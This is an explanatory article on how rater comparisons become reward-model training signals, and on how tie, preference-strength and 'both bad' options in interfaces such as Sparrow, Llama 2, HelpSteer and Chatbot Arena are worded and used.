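# Tie, preference-strength and "neither acceptable" options when raters compare AI responses

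## How a comparison becomes a reward, and what it leaves out

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on human comparisons. A person, called a rater, reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. The company collects tens of thousands of these choices or more and trains the assistant to write the kind of response that raters preferred. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When the interface requires raters to pick one of the two responses as better, the comparison is called a forced choice.

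Suppose a user has fallen out with his neighbour and asks for help making the man's life miserable until he moves away. One response lays out a detailed plan, with a timetable and advice on not getting caught. The other vaguely suggests being unfriendly until the neighbour takes the hint. Neither response declines or suggests talking to the neighbour. A rater who must pick the better one can defend either vote, since the detailed response does more of what the user asked and the vague one would probably do the neighbour less harm.

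Which response raters choose depends a good deal on their instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that about 40 contractors put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data, and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. Under the rule for training data, the detailed plan probably wins. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two separate collections at the AI company Anthropic. In one, raters picked the more helpful and honest response. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, and the response they didn't pick was treated as the better one. Under that second rule the vague answer wins, but under either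 rule the winning response helps a man harass his neighbour and is labelled "chosen" in the data.

### From votes to scores

Raters cannot read everything an assistant writes during training, so developers build a reward model as a substitute. It takes a request and a response and returns a single number, the score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes how developers usually build one. They start with an existing language model and add a small output layer that converts its internal state at the end of the response into the score. They then adjust the whole model until its scores agree with the raters' votes.

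The argument for asking raters to compare responses, rather than score each one out of ten, is that people find comparing easier. As Zhao (2026) puts it in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a rater may have no idea whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two responses is safer or more accurate.

To get from votes to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength, and the chance that a judge prefers item A to item B is A's share of their combined strength. If each strength is written as *e* raised to a score *r*, the formula becomes

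$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Its input is the score gap, which is one response's score minus the other's. A gap of 0 predicts an even split of votes, a gap of 1 predicts that 73% go to the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 3 predicts that 95% do.

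If the reward model gives the vague answer about the neighbour a score of 2 and the detailed plan a score of 1, the gap is 1. Since 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹) is 0.73, the model predicts that the vague answer wins 73% of the time. That is a fairly typical level of agreement, as the InstructGPT raters agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

Training compares the prediction with the actual vote by means of a loss, a number that the training procedure tries to make small. The plain ranking loss for one vote is

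$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the rater picked the vague answer, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater picked the detailed plan, which the reward model scored lower and gave only a 27% chance of being picked, the loss is 1.31. Training then adjusts the reward model to raise the score of the rater's choice relative to the other response, and the adjustment is larger when the model gave that choice a lower probability.

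The gradients of the loss with respect to the two scores are equal in size and opposite in sign. When the chosen score is already 1 higher than the rejected score, the vote raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected one, each with a gradient of size 0.27. No vote lowers both scores, so a rater who finds both plans appalling has no way to express that.

Longer rankings do not change this. The InstructGPT raters ranked four to nine responses at a time, and the researchers split each ranking into all its pairs (36 for nine responses) before applying the same loss. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the objective needs no absolute labels, only pairs in the right order, which is a large part of its appeal.

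The formula idealises raters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists its assumptions: preferences never run in a circle, one number captures everything that matters about a response, only the difference between scores counts, and it makes no difference who is judging. Real votes often break these assumptions, but a reward model can still predict votes well, at least on responses like those it was trained on. Bai and colleagues checked how often raters preferred the higher-scoring response at each size of score gap. For a reward model trained only on helpfulness votes, the results lay very close to the logistic curve. For one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness votes, the predictions were slightly too cautious.

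### The missing zero

Subtracting 3 from both scores in the example changes the vague answer's score from 2 to −1 and the detailed plan's from 1 to −2. The gap is still 1, the predicted split is still 73 to 27, and the loss on every possible vote is the same. The votes therefore can't show whether both responses are decent or both are bad, no matter how many are collected, and neither can the fact that a score is positive or negative.

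This property is called shift invariance. Adding the same number *c* to the scores of all responses to a request changes no predicted comparison, because (*r*_A + *c*) − (*r*_B + *c*) equals *r*_A − *r*_B. Zhao points out that *c* may be different for every request, so a score of 2 on the neighbour request need not mean the same thing as a score of 2 on a request for a soup recipe.

Bai and colleagues convert their scores into Elo points, the unit used to rate chess players, at about 174 points per unit of score. As with these scores, only the differences between chess ratings matter, so adding 500 points to every player's rating would not change the forecast for any game. The ratings predict who is likely to beat whom, but they don't measure whether anyone plays well by an outside standard.

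Researchers who study human judgment knew of the problem long before language models. Bockenholt (2004), in *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings*, wrote that comparisons cannot recover the scale's origin, or zero point. A person's preference for one item over another doesn't show whether they find either attractive.

Replacing "attractive" with "morally acceptable" shows the difficulty with the neighbour example. The votes carry relative moral information. If the raters were judging by harm, a win for the vague answer shows that they thought it the less harmful of the two. But a forced choice between two bad plans gives no absolute moral information, because it doesn't show whether either plan is morally acceptable in itself.

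More comparisons would not show which responses are acceptable. Suppose we add a third response, which declines to help and offers to draft a civil letter to the neighbour instead, and nearly every rater prefers it to both plans. The three scores might come out as 5, 2 and 1, or equally as 2, −1 and −2. You and I would say that the letter is fine and the plans are not, but we would be relying on our own judgement rather than the votes. Raters who had no objection to harassment, but thought the letter more likely to work, could have voted the same way.

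Developers have known this from the start, and they handle it by convention. The InstructGPT paper notes that the loss is "invariant to shifts in reward" and sets the zero so that responses written by its human contractors score 0 on average. This applies the same shift to every request, although the loss would allow a different shift for each one. A response can also be worse than the average human-written one and still be acceptable. Bai and colleagues call their scores "not directly meaningful" and look at the differences between them instead.

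The InstructGPT raters also gave absolute judgments. They rated overall quality from 1 to 7 and marked whether a response gave harmful advice or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. The reward model's loss uses none of these judgments, only the rankings. The researchers dropped an earlier absolute question, whether a response was "potentially harmful", because answering it took too much guesswork about how people would use the text.

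The missing zero does little damage when training an assistant, which may be one reason forced choice has lasted. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) still describes learning a reward model from pairwise comparisons as the standard approach. Training normally rewards the assistant for high scores and penalises it for drifting too far from the model it started as. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows that, under this arrangement, two reward models lead to the same best assistant if their scores differ only by a constant for each request. Suppose the starting model answers the neighbour request with the vague plan half the time and the detailed plan the other half. With a penalty weight of 1, the best trained assistant gives the vague plan 73% of the time and the detailed plan 27%, whether the scores are 2 and 1 or −1 and −2.

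That result is more reassuring to an engineer than to the neighbour. If the starting model never writes a refusal, training on these scores produces a model that still helps with the harmful request, but more vaguely.

### When every response is bad

The zero is needed to judge whether a response is good enough to use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a raw score from a Bradley-Terry reward model cannot be used for safety gating, the practice of blocking responses that fall below some standard, without a further layer of calibration. Safety gating requires an acceptability threshold, a score below which a rater would reject the response whatever it was compared with. Forced choices alone cannot locate this threshold because of shift invariance.

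The problem is worst in best-of-N sampling, where the assistant writes N responses to a request, the reward model scores them all, and the user receives the one with the highest score. If the two plans for harassing the neighbour are the only candidates, the user gets the vague one, and its score doesn't indicate that neither plan should be sent. Drawing more responses helps only if an acceptable one turns up. If the assistant produces an acceptable response to this request one time in a hundred, 32 independent draws will contain none about 72% of the time. Developers also use reward models to select responses for further training, as *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes, so the least bad of several unacceptable responses can become a training example for the next model.

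Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, measured a version of this with a small language model that continued film reviews. They used an automatic sentiment classifier as the true judge, so "acceptable" meant sufficiently positive in tone. Over 1,000 prompts, the winning response passed the reward model but failed the judge 104 times when the language model wrote one response per prompt and 210 times when it wrote 32, even though average quality rose.

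No human rater took part, and cheerful film reviews are very different from harassment. Rho and Lee trained their reward model with an outside option, which let the simulated rater take neither response, so a score of zero marked the line between acceptable and unacceptable. The errors arose because the highest of many noisy scores is often one that the noise has inflated. Ordinary reward models, trained only on forced choices, have the same noise but no such line, so no one could use their scores to count the failures.

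However, raters don't always have to choose one response over another. A tie option lets them say that neither response is better. A preference-strength rating lets them grade how much better the chosen response is, and some developers convert this rating into a margin that they subtract from the score gap in the loss. A "neither" option, worded for example as "both are bad", lets raters reject all the responses shown.

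Even when the interface offers these answers, they may not reach the reward model. Bai and colleagues let raters indicate how strong their preference was, but discarded the weakest preferences, gave the rest equal weight and included no ties. Lambert describes reducing graded answers to "chosen" and "rejected" as the most common practice. A rater comparing the two plans for the neighbour might call them equally good, call the vague one much better, or refuse them both. Which of these answers, if any, can be used to train a reward model to recognise that a response is unacceptable in itself?

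## The options raters are given and how they are worded

A rater who is shown two plans for harassing a neighbour and finds both appalling can only report this if the interface has an option for it, and many don't. Where the option exists, the instructions matter as much as the label, because researchers have used similar labels for quite different judgments.

### Ties, "can't tell" and "bad"

The tie option predates the chatbots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained reward models on judgments of simulated robots and Atari video games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and selected the one in which "better things happen". They pressed the left or right arrow key to choose a clip, the up key for "tie" and the down key for "can't tell".

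Christiano and colleagues describe their method as letting a rater call the two clips equally good or report being unable to compare them. The contractors' instructions, worded slightly differently, were to click "tie" if both clips looked about the same and "can't tell" if they didn't understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate.

Two clips can look about the same because both are bad. In one task, the robot had to keep a pendulum pointing upwards, and the instructions told contractors to expect "a lot of ties where the pendulum has fallen". The researchers described a tie as meaning the clips were "equally good", even though both clips in these ties showed failures.

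The instructions also prevented some ties. A four-legged robot was supposed to stay upright, but if neither robot in a pair managed it, the contractor could pick the one moving faster to the right. For the Atari games, contractors had to keep "can't tell" to a minimum unless they were truly confused. They could treat a clip that began after the player had died as average play. This is an absolute judgment, but contractors could use it only to decide which clip won.

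*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, an assistant that DeepMind built to answer factual questions. Raters saw an unfinished conversation with two to five possible continuations and picked the best. They could also mark all the continuations as "bad", and in some of the data collections they could declare a tie.

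A rater could therefore reject the whole set. But if four continuations were awful and one was passable, she would presumably pick the passable one, and her vote would show only that the other four were worse.

"Bad" was also a broad label. Glaese and colleagues say it indicated that all the responses were of low quality, which could cover a dull or irrelevant answer as easily as a cruel one. They asked about harm in a separate task. In that task, a rater tried to make Sparrow break one named rule, such as a rule against threats, and then judged whether it had done so on a five-step scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow", with "unsure" in the middle. Many of the raters who compared responses had never done this task, and the researchers suspected that some had picked rule-breaking responses without realising it. If so, raters might not have marked a set of harmful responses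 as "bad".

### Forced choice with degrees

When Meta trained its Llama 2 models in 2023, each rater wrote a prompt, read two responses and had to choose one. She then showed how strongly she preferred it by calling it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure".

The weakest of these answers partly serves as a tie option, since a rater who sees no real difference will probably choose it, but she must still name a winner. It also doesn't distinguish between finding the responses nearly equal and being unable to judge them. A doctor who has studied two pieces of medical advice and found almost no difference gives the same answer as someone who understood neither. A rater who rejected both responses could not say so in the comparison itself, although Meta collected a separate safety label for part of the data.

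Meta used another scale to compare its finished models with their competitors. It asked raters which response was better ("helpful while also being safe and honest") and offered seven answers from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with "About the same" in the middle. The company therefore accepted ties when evaluating models but not when collecting training data. It did not explain the difference, but one plausible reason is that a tie is a valid result when comparing two models, while the plain ranking loss requires one response to be marked as better.

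Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) gave raters no tie option but let them reject both responses. Raters chose from seven answers. Six were for calling one response "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, and the seventh was "Neither response is valid".

The researchers left out a tie option to discourage raters from avoiding a decision. They thought that raters who had to choose would look more closely at differences, even apparently minor ones, and so give more robust information about their preferences. They said the forced choices used at Anthropic and Meta inspired this approach.

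Their data provide some support for this view. The same raters had scored each response separately for helpfulness on a five-point scale. Among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, 45.5% still showed a consistent preference for one response. If raters had been given a tie button, they might have marked many of those pairs as ties, and the preference would have been lost.

However, the instructions may have created some of this consistency. Raters who considered two responses otherwise tied had to prefer the shorter one, and could use their own judgment only if both were the same length. Raters who follow this rule will agree about tied pairs, but only because they are all choosing the shorter response. Wang and colleagues also found that some raters described the two responses as equal in their written justifications, although the interface didn't offer that answer.

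### What makes a response "valid"

Wang and colleagues intended "Neither response is valid" for pairs so bad that choosing the better response would be pointless. Their guidelines told raters to choose it when neither response followed the instructions or gave a correct answer, and to reserve it for "egregious issues". If both responses did what the prompt asked without a critical error, the rater had to state a preference, even if both could be much improved.

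In one worked example in the guidelines, the question is what time it is in Singapore when it is 1pm in San Francisco, and the two responses are 8pm and 10pm. The right answer is 4am or 5am the next day, depending on daylight saving time. 10pm is closer, but the extra two hours of accuracy would not help a traveller, and the guidelines reject both responses.

The two plans for harassing the neighbour would probably fare better. The guidelines put following the user's instructions first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and harm is not among the criteria. The detailed plan does everything the user asked, so a rater who applied the criteria literally could hardly call it invalid and would more likely mark it "better" or "much better" than the vague plan. Even when a "neither" option is available and the rater follows her instructions conscientiously, her vote may not reveal any moral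 objection.

In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a larger dataset of over 40,000 comparisons, the same team kept these seven options but adjusted the criteria for particular kinds of task. For example, raters had to penalise responses in the wrong language and check whether code had enough comments to be readable. The researchers also filtered out tasks with potentially harmful or illegal content before collecting the votes. Raters should therefore rarely have seen a pair like the two harassment plans, and a vote for "neither" in this dataset is much more likely to concern a broken program than a harmful suggestion.

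The released data includes comparisons marked "A = B", but no rater gave that answer. The researchers averaged the three most similar votes on each comparison and rounded the result. If two raters slightly preferred one response and the third slightly preferred the other, the average rounded to zero. "A = B" can therefore mean that raters with definite preferences disagreed.

### Separating good ties from bad ones

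Some interfaces have two buttons for pairs without a winner. Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, lets visitors put a question to two anonymous models and then vote that A is better, B is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. Visitors apply their own standards, so one may click "both are bad" because both models got a sum wrong, another because both refused a harmless request, and a third because both answers were offensive.

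The professional raters who evaluated Aya, a 2024 model that works in 101 languages, could choose "both good" or "both bad", and had another label for prompts that made no sense. The instructions allowed the tie labels "only if you really can't decide". Raters were then supposed to choose "both good" if the two responses followed the guidelines to a similar degree, and "both bad" if neither could fulfil the task or follow the rules.

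These instructions are harder to apply than the labels suggest. The condition for "both good" is about similarity, so two equally mediocre responses could qualify. Raters were also told to pick the response that followed the guidelines more closely, even if imperfectly, which makes it unclear what to do when both responses are bad but one is slightly better. In practice, raters argued that "both bad" was the right label when both responses were wrong in different ways. An automated judge in the same evaluation could not distinguish the two kinds of tie, because it was instructed to answer "TIE" whether the responses were equally good or equally bad.

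In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow principles drawn from Islamic ethics, theology and law. Three senior scholars then compared the models' responses by an explicitly ethical standard, without knowing which model had written which. They could answer "A is Better", "B is Better", "Tie" or "Both Fail".

In this study, a tie meant that both responses were of comparably high quality and neither was clearly preferable. "Both Fail" meant that neither response adequately addressed the prompt, or that both contained critical errors that made them unsuitable. Sencar and colleagues offered both options so that they could count equal success and equal failure separately. The definitions leave a small gap, because two responses that are adequate but undistinguished fit neither one.

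Because the scholars were judging responses against an ethical framework, a vote for "Both Fail" could mean that a scholar morally disapproved of both responses or that both had misquoted a source. Before the new training, when the scholars were looking for weaknesses in existing models, they had rated responses more directly, labelling each one "great", "acceptable" or "unacceptable" without comparing it to another.

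| Interface | Use of the votes | Preference strength | Tie option | "Neither" option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot and Atari clips, 2017 | Training | None | "Tie" | None |
| Sparrow, 2022 | Training and evaluation | None | In some collections | All responses "bad" |
| Llama 2 training data, 2023 | Training | Four degrees | None | None |
| Llama 2 evaluation, 2023 | Evaluation | Three degrees | "About the same" | None |
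| Chatbot Arena, from 2023 | Public ranking | None | "Tie" | "Both are bad" |
| Aya, 2024 | Evaluation | None | "Both good" | "Both bad" |
| HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, 2024–2025 | Training | Three degrees | None | "Neither response is valid" |
| Islamic ethics study, 2026 | Evaluation | None | "Tie" | "Both Fail" |

Only the 2017 interface had a separate answer for raters who could not judge what they saw. Llama 2's raters could say they were unsure, but the same answer also covered a negligible preference.

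These wordings come mainly from research papers and public datasets. Leading AI companies seem to publish little about the wording they use today, and their interfaces may well differ. Wang and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to judge data, which suggests that these companies still value such judgments.

### Five raters, one button

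Suppose a man asks an assistant whether to move his elderly father into a care home. One response stresses the father's wish to stay in his own house, and the other stresses that the son is exhausted and can't go on as he is. Five raters read both responses and all click "tie".

Anna thinks the responses are equally good. Ben thinks they are equally bad, because neither asks what medical care the father needs. Chloe knows nothing about care homes and can't tell which advice is sounder. David understands both responses, but he doesn't believe a duty to one's father and a duty to one's own health can be ranked against each other. Emma has a preference but keeps it to herself, because she feels it isn't her place to decide for another family.

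The database now contains five identical votes cast for five different reasons: the responses were equally good, they were equally bad, the rater didn't know enough to judge, the responses couldn't be compared, and the rater didn't want to choose. A developer who reads all five as "equally good" misreads every vote except Anna's.

A "both bad" button would separate Ben from Anna, and a "can't tell" button would suit Chloe, but none of the interfaces in the table has an answer that clearly fits David. Christiano and colleagues described their fourth answer as covering clips that a rater could not compare, which seems to describe David's position, but the instructions to contractors were about confusion, and David isn't confused.

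Emma might skip the task. Sparrow's raters could do so without penalty if a topic distressed them, and some of Nvidia's raters skipped comparisons they felt they couldn't rate well. A rater who skips doesn't have to give an answer she doesn't believe in. But unless raters have to give a reason, the developer can't tell whether a missing vote came from Emma, from Chloe or from someone who was taking a break.

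If an interface offered "both bad or can't judge" as a single answer, Ben's criticism of both responses and Chloe's lack of an opinion would become the same vote. The developer could no longer count a click on that button as a rejection, which would be a serious loss for anyone trying to learn which responses are unacceptable.

Forced choice doesn't remove these states of mind either. All five raters would have to pick a response, so their votes would look more decisive than the raters were. Under Nvidia's rule, those who saw no other difference would pick the shorter response.

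### The small-improvement test

Philosophers who study value can test whether two things that seem tied are really equal by making one slightly better and seeing whether it is then better than the other. Joseph Raz discussed this test in the 1980s, and Ruth Chang later developed the argument in detail.

If two job offers are exactly equal in value to you, an extra £100 a year on one of them should decide between them. But people torn between very different careers, such as law and music, often agree that the extra £100 would make the legal job better and yet remain just as torn. If so, the two careers were not equal in value to them to begin with.

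The test works for responses too. Call the response about the son's exhaustion A and the response about the father's wishes B. We then write A⁺, which is A with one useful sentence added, perhaps the suggestion that the son should visit a few care homes before deciding. If A and B have equal scores, and A⁺ scores higher than A, then A⁺ must also score higher than B:

$$r_A = r_B \ \text{ and } \ r_{A^+} > r_A \quad \Longrightarrow \quad r_{A^+} > r_B$$

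Anna thought that A and B were equally good, so if she considers A⁺ an improvement on A, she should now prefer A⁺ to B. David can agree that the new sentence improves A and still decline to rank A⁺ against B, because a tip about visiting care homes doesn't help settle how the two duties compare. A rater who prefers A⁺ to A but not to B did not regard A and B as equal, even if they chose the tie option.

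An ordinary reward model cannot represent David's view, because it gives each response a single number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Suppose raters split evenly between A and B and also between A⁺ and B, while 90% of them prefer A⁺ to A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two even splits require all three responses to have the same score, but the 90% preference for A⁺ over A requires A⁺ to score about 2.2 higher. No set of three scores fits all three results, so the reward model must get at least one of them wrong.

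A tie can survive the test even if the responses are comparable. Chloe might behave as David does because she can see that the extra sentence is helpful but still doesn't know whether A⁺ or B is the better advice. Some philosophers explain the career example similarly, arguing that one career really is better, or that it is vague which one is. Chang thinks the two can be "on a par", a fourth relation in addition to better, worse and equal.

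A rater may also click "tie" because she overlooks a small advantage or considers it too slight to mention, even though she would rank the responses if she could measure their merits precisely. The improvement is easy to spot when she compares A⁺ with A, because they are identical except for one sentence. It is harder to spot when she compares A⁺ with B, because they differ in almost every line. To reduce this problem, a researcher could make the improvement larger in steps and record when the rater stops choosing "tie". If she stops after a modest improvement, that suggests the responses were close in value. If she still chooses "tie" after a large one, she probably can't compare the responses, or doesn't know enough to try.

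The test would not distinguish Anna from Ben. If Ben really thinks the two responses are equally bad, adding the useful sentence to A should make him prefer A⁺, as Anna does. Likewise, a rater who finds the two harassment plans equally appalling might prefer the vague one once it includes a line about leaving the neighbour's children alone, and still think that no assistant should send it.

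## How often raters use each option, and what changes the rate

Between May 2023 and August 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast about 1.8 million votes. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, report that 18.7% of these votes were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad", so visitors picked no winner in more than a third of votes.

Published rates often merge the two answers or leave it unclear which one they count. *TODO* (2024), a paper on training with ties, gives a tie rate of 29.4% for an early Arena release, which probably includes both. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives a median of 11.4% across pairs of models that had at least 200 votes with a winner, possibly because it counted only the "tie" button. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes a later release of 140,000 conversations from 2025. That release records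 the two answers separately but comes without published shares.

The rejection rate depends partly on which models are compared. Chen and colleagues focused on 1.26 million votes on models that never changed. Visitors rejected both responses in 23.2% of votes on pairs of open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 13.0% of votes on pairs of fixed OpenAI or Anthropic versions. Among the strongest third of all pairs, the rate was still 14.5%.

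Language made little difference overall. The rate was 17.2% for English prompts, which implies about 17% for all other languages combined. For easy English prompts in single-turn conversations, it was 14.7%.

### What a draw reveals about two models

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, questioned whether a vote without a winner means that two models are equally good. They used three Arena datasets: 106,000 votes on text conversations, 24,000 on models that search the web and 30,000 on models that interpret images. Roughly 30–40% of the votes in each dataset had no winner. They counted all of these as draws, so their results do not separate ties from rejections of both responses.

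Arena-style rankings usually treat a draw as chess does. Under the Elo system, model A's rating changes after each vote by

$$K\,(y - E_A)$$

where *y* is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, *E*_A is the result that the current ratings predict, and *K* sets the size of the step. Suppose A is rated 1100 and B 1000, so that *E*_A is 0.64. A visitor asks for the capital of France, both models answer "Paris", and the visitor clicks "tie". With *K* at 32, A loses about 4.5 points and B gains them, although the question gave A no chance to show that it was better.

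To find out whether updating the ratings after draws helps, Tang and colleagues replayed the votes in the order visitors cast them, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating the ratings. They predicted a draw when the two models' predicted chances of winning were close enough. They then repeated the process without updating the ratings after draws, but still predicted the results of those votes.

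Ignoring draws when updating ratings improved predictions in 11 of the 12 combinations of four rating systems and three datasets. The average relative gain ranged from 0.5% for TrueSkill to 3.0% for Elo. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain did not come just from using less data. Ignoring draws also improved predictions of the draws themselves.

The gains are small, with accuracy rising from 46.3% to 47.3% for the Bradley-Terry system on the web-search data. Still, it is striking that the ratings improved without the draws, which were a third of the votes. The result is evidence against moving two ratings closer together after every draw. It doesn't show that draws contain no information about the models, because a smaller adjustment might have worked better than either a full one or none.

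Tang and colleagues then looked for a better explanation of draws. They sampled 3,000 text votes and had GPT-4.1 rate each question from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on questions rated 0 for difficulty, so if 35% of other questions end in a draw, about 48% of these do. Draws were also 1.35 times as likely on questions rated 0 for subjectivity, while the most subjective questions were more likely than others to produce a winner.

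This makes sense if most models can answer very easy questions and if objective questions have one right answher that both models can give. Chen and colleagues found that raters rejected both responses less often than average on easy prompts, so the extra draws that Tang and colleagues found on very easy questions were probably ties between two good responses. Hard questions may produce fewer ties and more rejections, and these changes could partly cancel out when researchers count both outcomes as draws.

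Tang and colleagues also found that draws were hardly more common between models with similar ratings. The risk ratio for a draw fell noticeably below 1 only in the tenth of votes with the widest rating gaps, where it was between 0.89 and 0.96. By contrast, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* reports more ties between closely matched models. The median tie rate was 21.1% among model pairs that split their decisive votes almost evenly, nearly twice the median for all pairs. The correlation between a pair's tie rate and its winning margin was −0.575.

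One of the two analyses compares pairs of models by their overall record against each other, which averages out differences between questions. The other looks at individual votes, where one model's slight general advantage may matter much less than whether the question was easy. Arena's choice of pairs could also weaken the link between closeness and ties. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) explains that the site concentrates votes on models of similar performance because those are the hardest to rank, so very uneven matches are relatively scarce. Similar performance probably does make ties more likely, but a single tie is weak evidence that two models perform similarly.

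### The same responses, a different question

Tie rates can change greatly when raters judge the same responses by a different standard. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for testing AI judges, people compared responses in seven languages for overall quality and for specific qualities such as relevance and safety. English-speaking raters declared a tie on overall quality in 13.8% of pairs and on safety in 96.0%. Across the seven languages, tie rates ranged from 2.0% to 33.5% for overall quality and from 85.5% to 99.0% for safety.

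The most likely reason is that few of the responses were unsafe, so the two responses in a pair were usually about equally safe. Pairs of equally unsafe responses would also have counted as ties.

Some differences between the languages seem to reflect differences between groups of raters more than differences between the responses. Raters comparing how natural two responses sounded declared a tie in 2.5% of Hindi pairs and 95.1% of French pairs. The models are unlikely to have written equally natural responses in nearly every French pair but almost no Hindi pairs.

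How often raters choose a "neither" option also depends on the question. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) studied whether misleading hints lead models to wrong answers on reasoning problems. To check their automatic scoring, they had people with science or technical degrees compare 1,500 pairs of responses while seeing the correct answer. These raters chose "tie" for 36.5% of pairs and "both bad / cannot judge" for 8.3%.

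Those averages combine very different rates. When the raters compared two individual responses, they used the second answer for 11.2% to 14.4% of pairs, most often when the problem came with a misleading hint. When they compared two models across several versions of the same problem, they never used it in 500 comparisons. A model that fails one version may succeed on another, so raters rarely have grounds to reject both models. Because the label also covers "cannot judge", some uses of it may not have been rejections, but these raters had the answer key and probably needed "cannot judge" less than most.

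*SlopBench* (2026) gives a rougher figure from a public website where visitors pick the "sloppier" of two texts, meaning the one that reads more like repetitive AI writing, or mark both. They marked both in 378 of 1,587 accepted votes (24%). However, the site's two vote counts don't match, and the paper does not rely on 1,587 as a sample size.

### Three scholars and 150 pairs

In the Islamic ethics study, the three scholars compared a baseline model with one trained on examples of good responses, then compared that model with one also trained on expert preferences. The second comparison was much closer, and ties rose from 19.8% to 36.4% of judgments. "Both Fail" barely changed, from 14.4% to 14.7%.

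That is roughly the pattern we would expect if raters use "tie" for responses of similar quality and "Both Fail" for bad ones. The table lists these figures with the other rates that separate the two answers.

| Comparison | Votes or judgments | Tie | "Neither" option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 2023–2024 (Chen and colleagues) | 1,795,852 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Islamic ethics: baseline and trained model (Sencar and colleagues) | 450 | 19.8% | 14.4% |
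| Islamic ethics: two trained models (Sencar and colleagues) | 450 | 36.4% | 14.7% |
| Reasoning problems (Sun and colleagues) | 1,500 | 36.5% | 8.3%, including "cannot judge" |

The scholars disagreed widely, which their averages don't show. On the same 150 pairs from the first comparison, one scholar chose "Both Fail" 32.0% of the time, a second 6.0% and the third 5.3%. On the 50 of those questions that the third scholar had written, the first scholar rejected both responses 42% of the time and the second 4%.

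All three raters had helped develop the ethical framework and had the same written definition of "Both Fail", but their agreement across the four possible answers was low, at 0.142 (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). All three still preferred the trained model to the baseline overall, so they agreed much more about which model had improved than about which responses were good enough.

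A developer who hired only the first scholar would estimate that about a third of the pairs contained no adequate response, compared with about one in eighteen if the developer had hired only one of the other scholars.

### Raters who become harder to please

Raters also change over time. Models on Chatbot Arena improved between May 2023 and August 2024. A typical model from the end of that period would be expected to score about 78% against one from the beginning, counting a tie as half a win. Yet visitors rejected both responses in 20.6% of votes in the last month, compared with 19.4% in the first.

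Chen and colleagues explain this by tracking models that stayed the same. For a given unchanged pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 to compare directly, and the rate rose for all fourteen, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%. The share of ties on unchanged pairs stayed flat. The stronger model's share of the votes with a winner also stayed flat in 2024.

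Visitors who returned over a month or more became harsher by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers were also harsher the later they arrived, even on their first recorded vote. The researchers suggest that people raised their standards as they got used to better AI, which seems the most natural reading.

They also tested several other explanations, and the increase remained when they accounted for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, and when they looked only at periods between changes to the website. However, the data did not include the text of the prompts, so the researchers could not rule out that visitors had begun asking harder questions in ways the difficulty labels missed. They identified returning visitors by network address, which several people can share. They also could not tell whether visitors wanted better answers or had become quicker to spot flaws.

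*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta collected comparisons for its training data in 14 weekly batches, with 5,561 in the first and 249,356 in the last. Over that period, the share of votes for "negligibly better / unsure" rose sharply and the share for "significantly better" fell. The paper shows the change in a chart but doesn't give the percentages.

Touvron and colleagues say close calls became more common because each new batch used responses from improved models, and raters found it harder to choose between "two equally high-quality responses". That is plausible, but Meta also kept adding raters and deliberately moved them from simple prompts to more complex ones, and the average response grew by more than half. With longer answers to harder questions, more of these votes may have come from raters who were unsure. High quality can't explain every close call,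 since raters in Meta's separate safety collection labelled both responses unsafe in 35% of pairs.

### Strong judgments and hedged ones

Raters for Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference had no tie button, but their averaged votes still rounded to zero, meaning no clear winner, for 22% of the 9,125 pairs. That is more than the share of ties on Chatbot Arena, where visitors had a tie button, but Nvidia's zeros came from raters disagreeing, not from raters choosing a tie. The 22% also leaves out the worst disagreements, because Wang and colleagues had already removed about 10% of tasks where the votes were too far apart.

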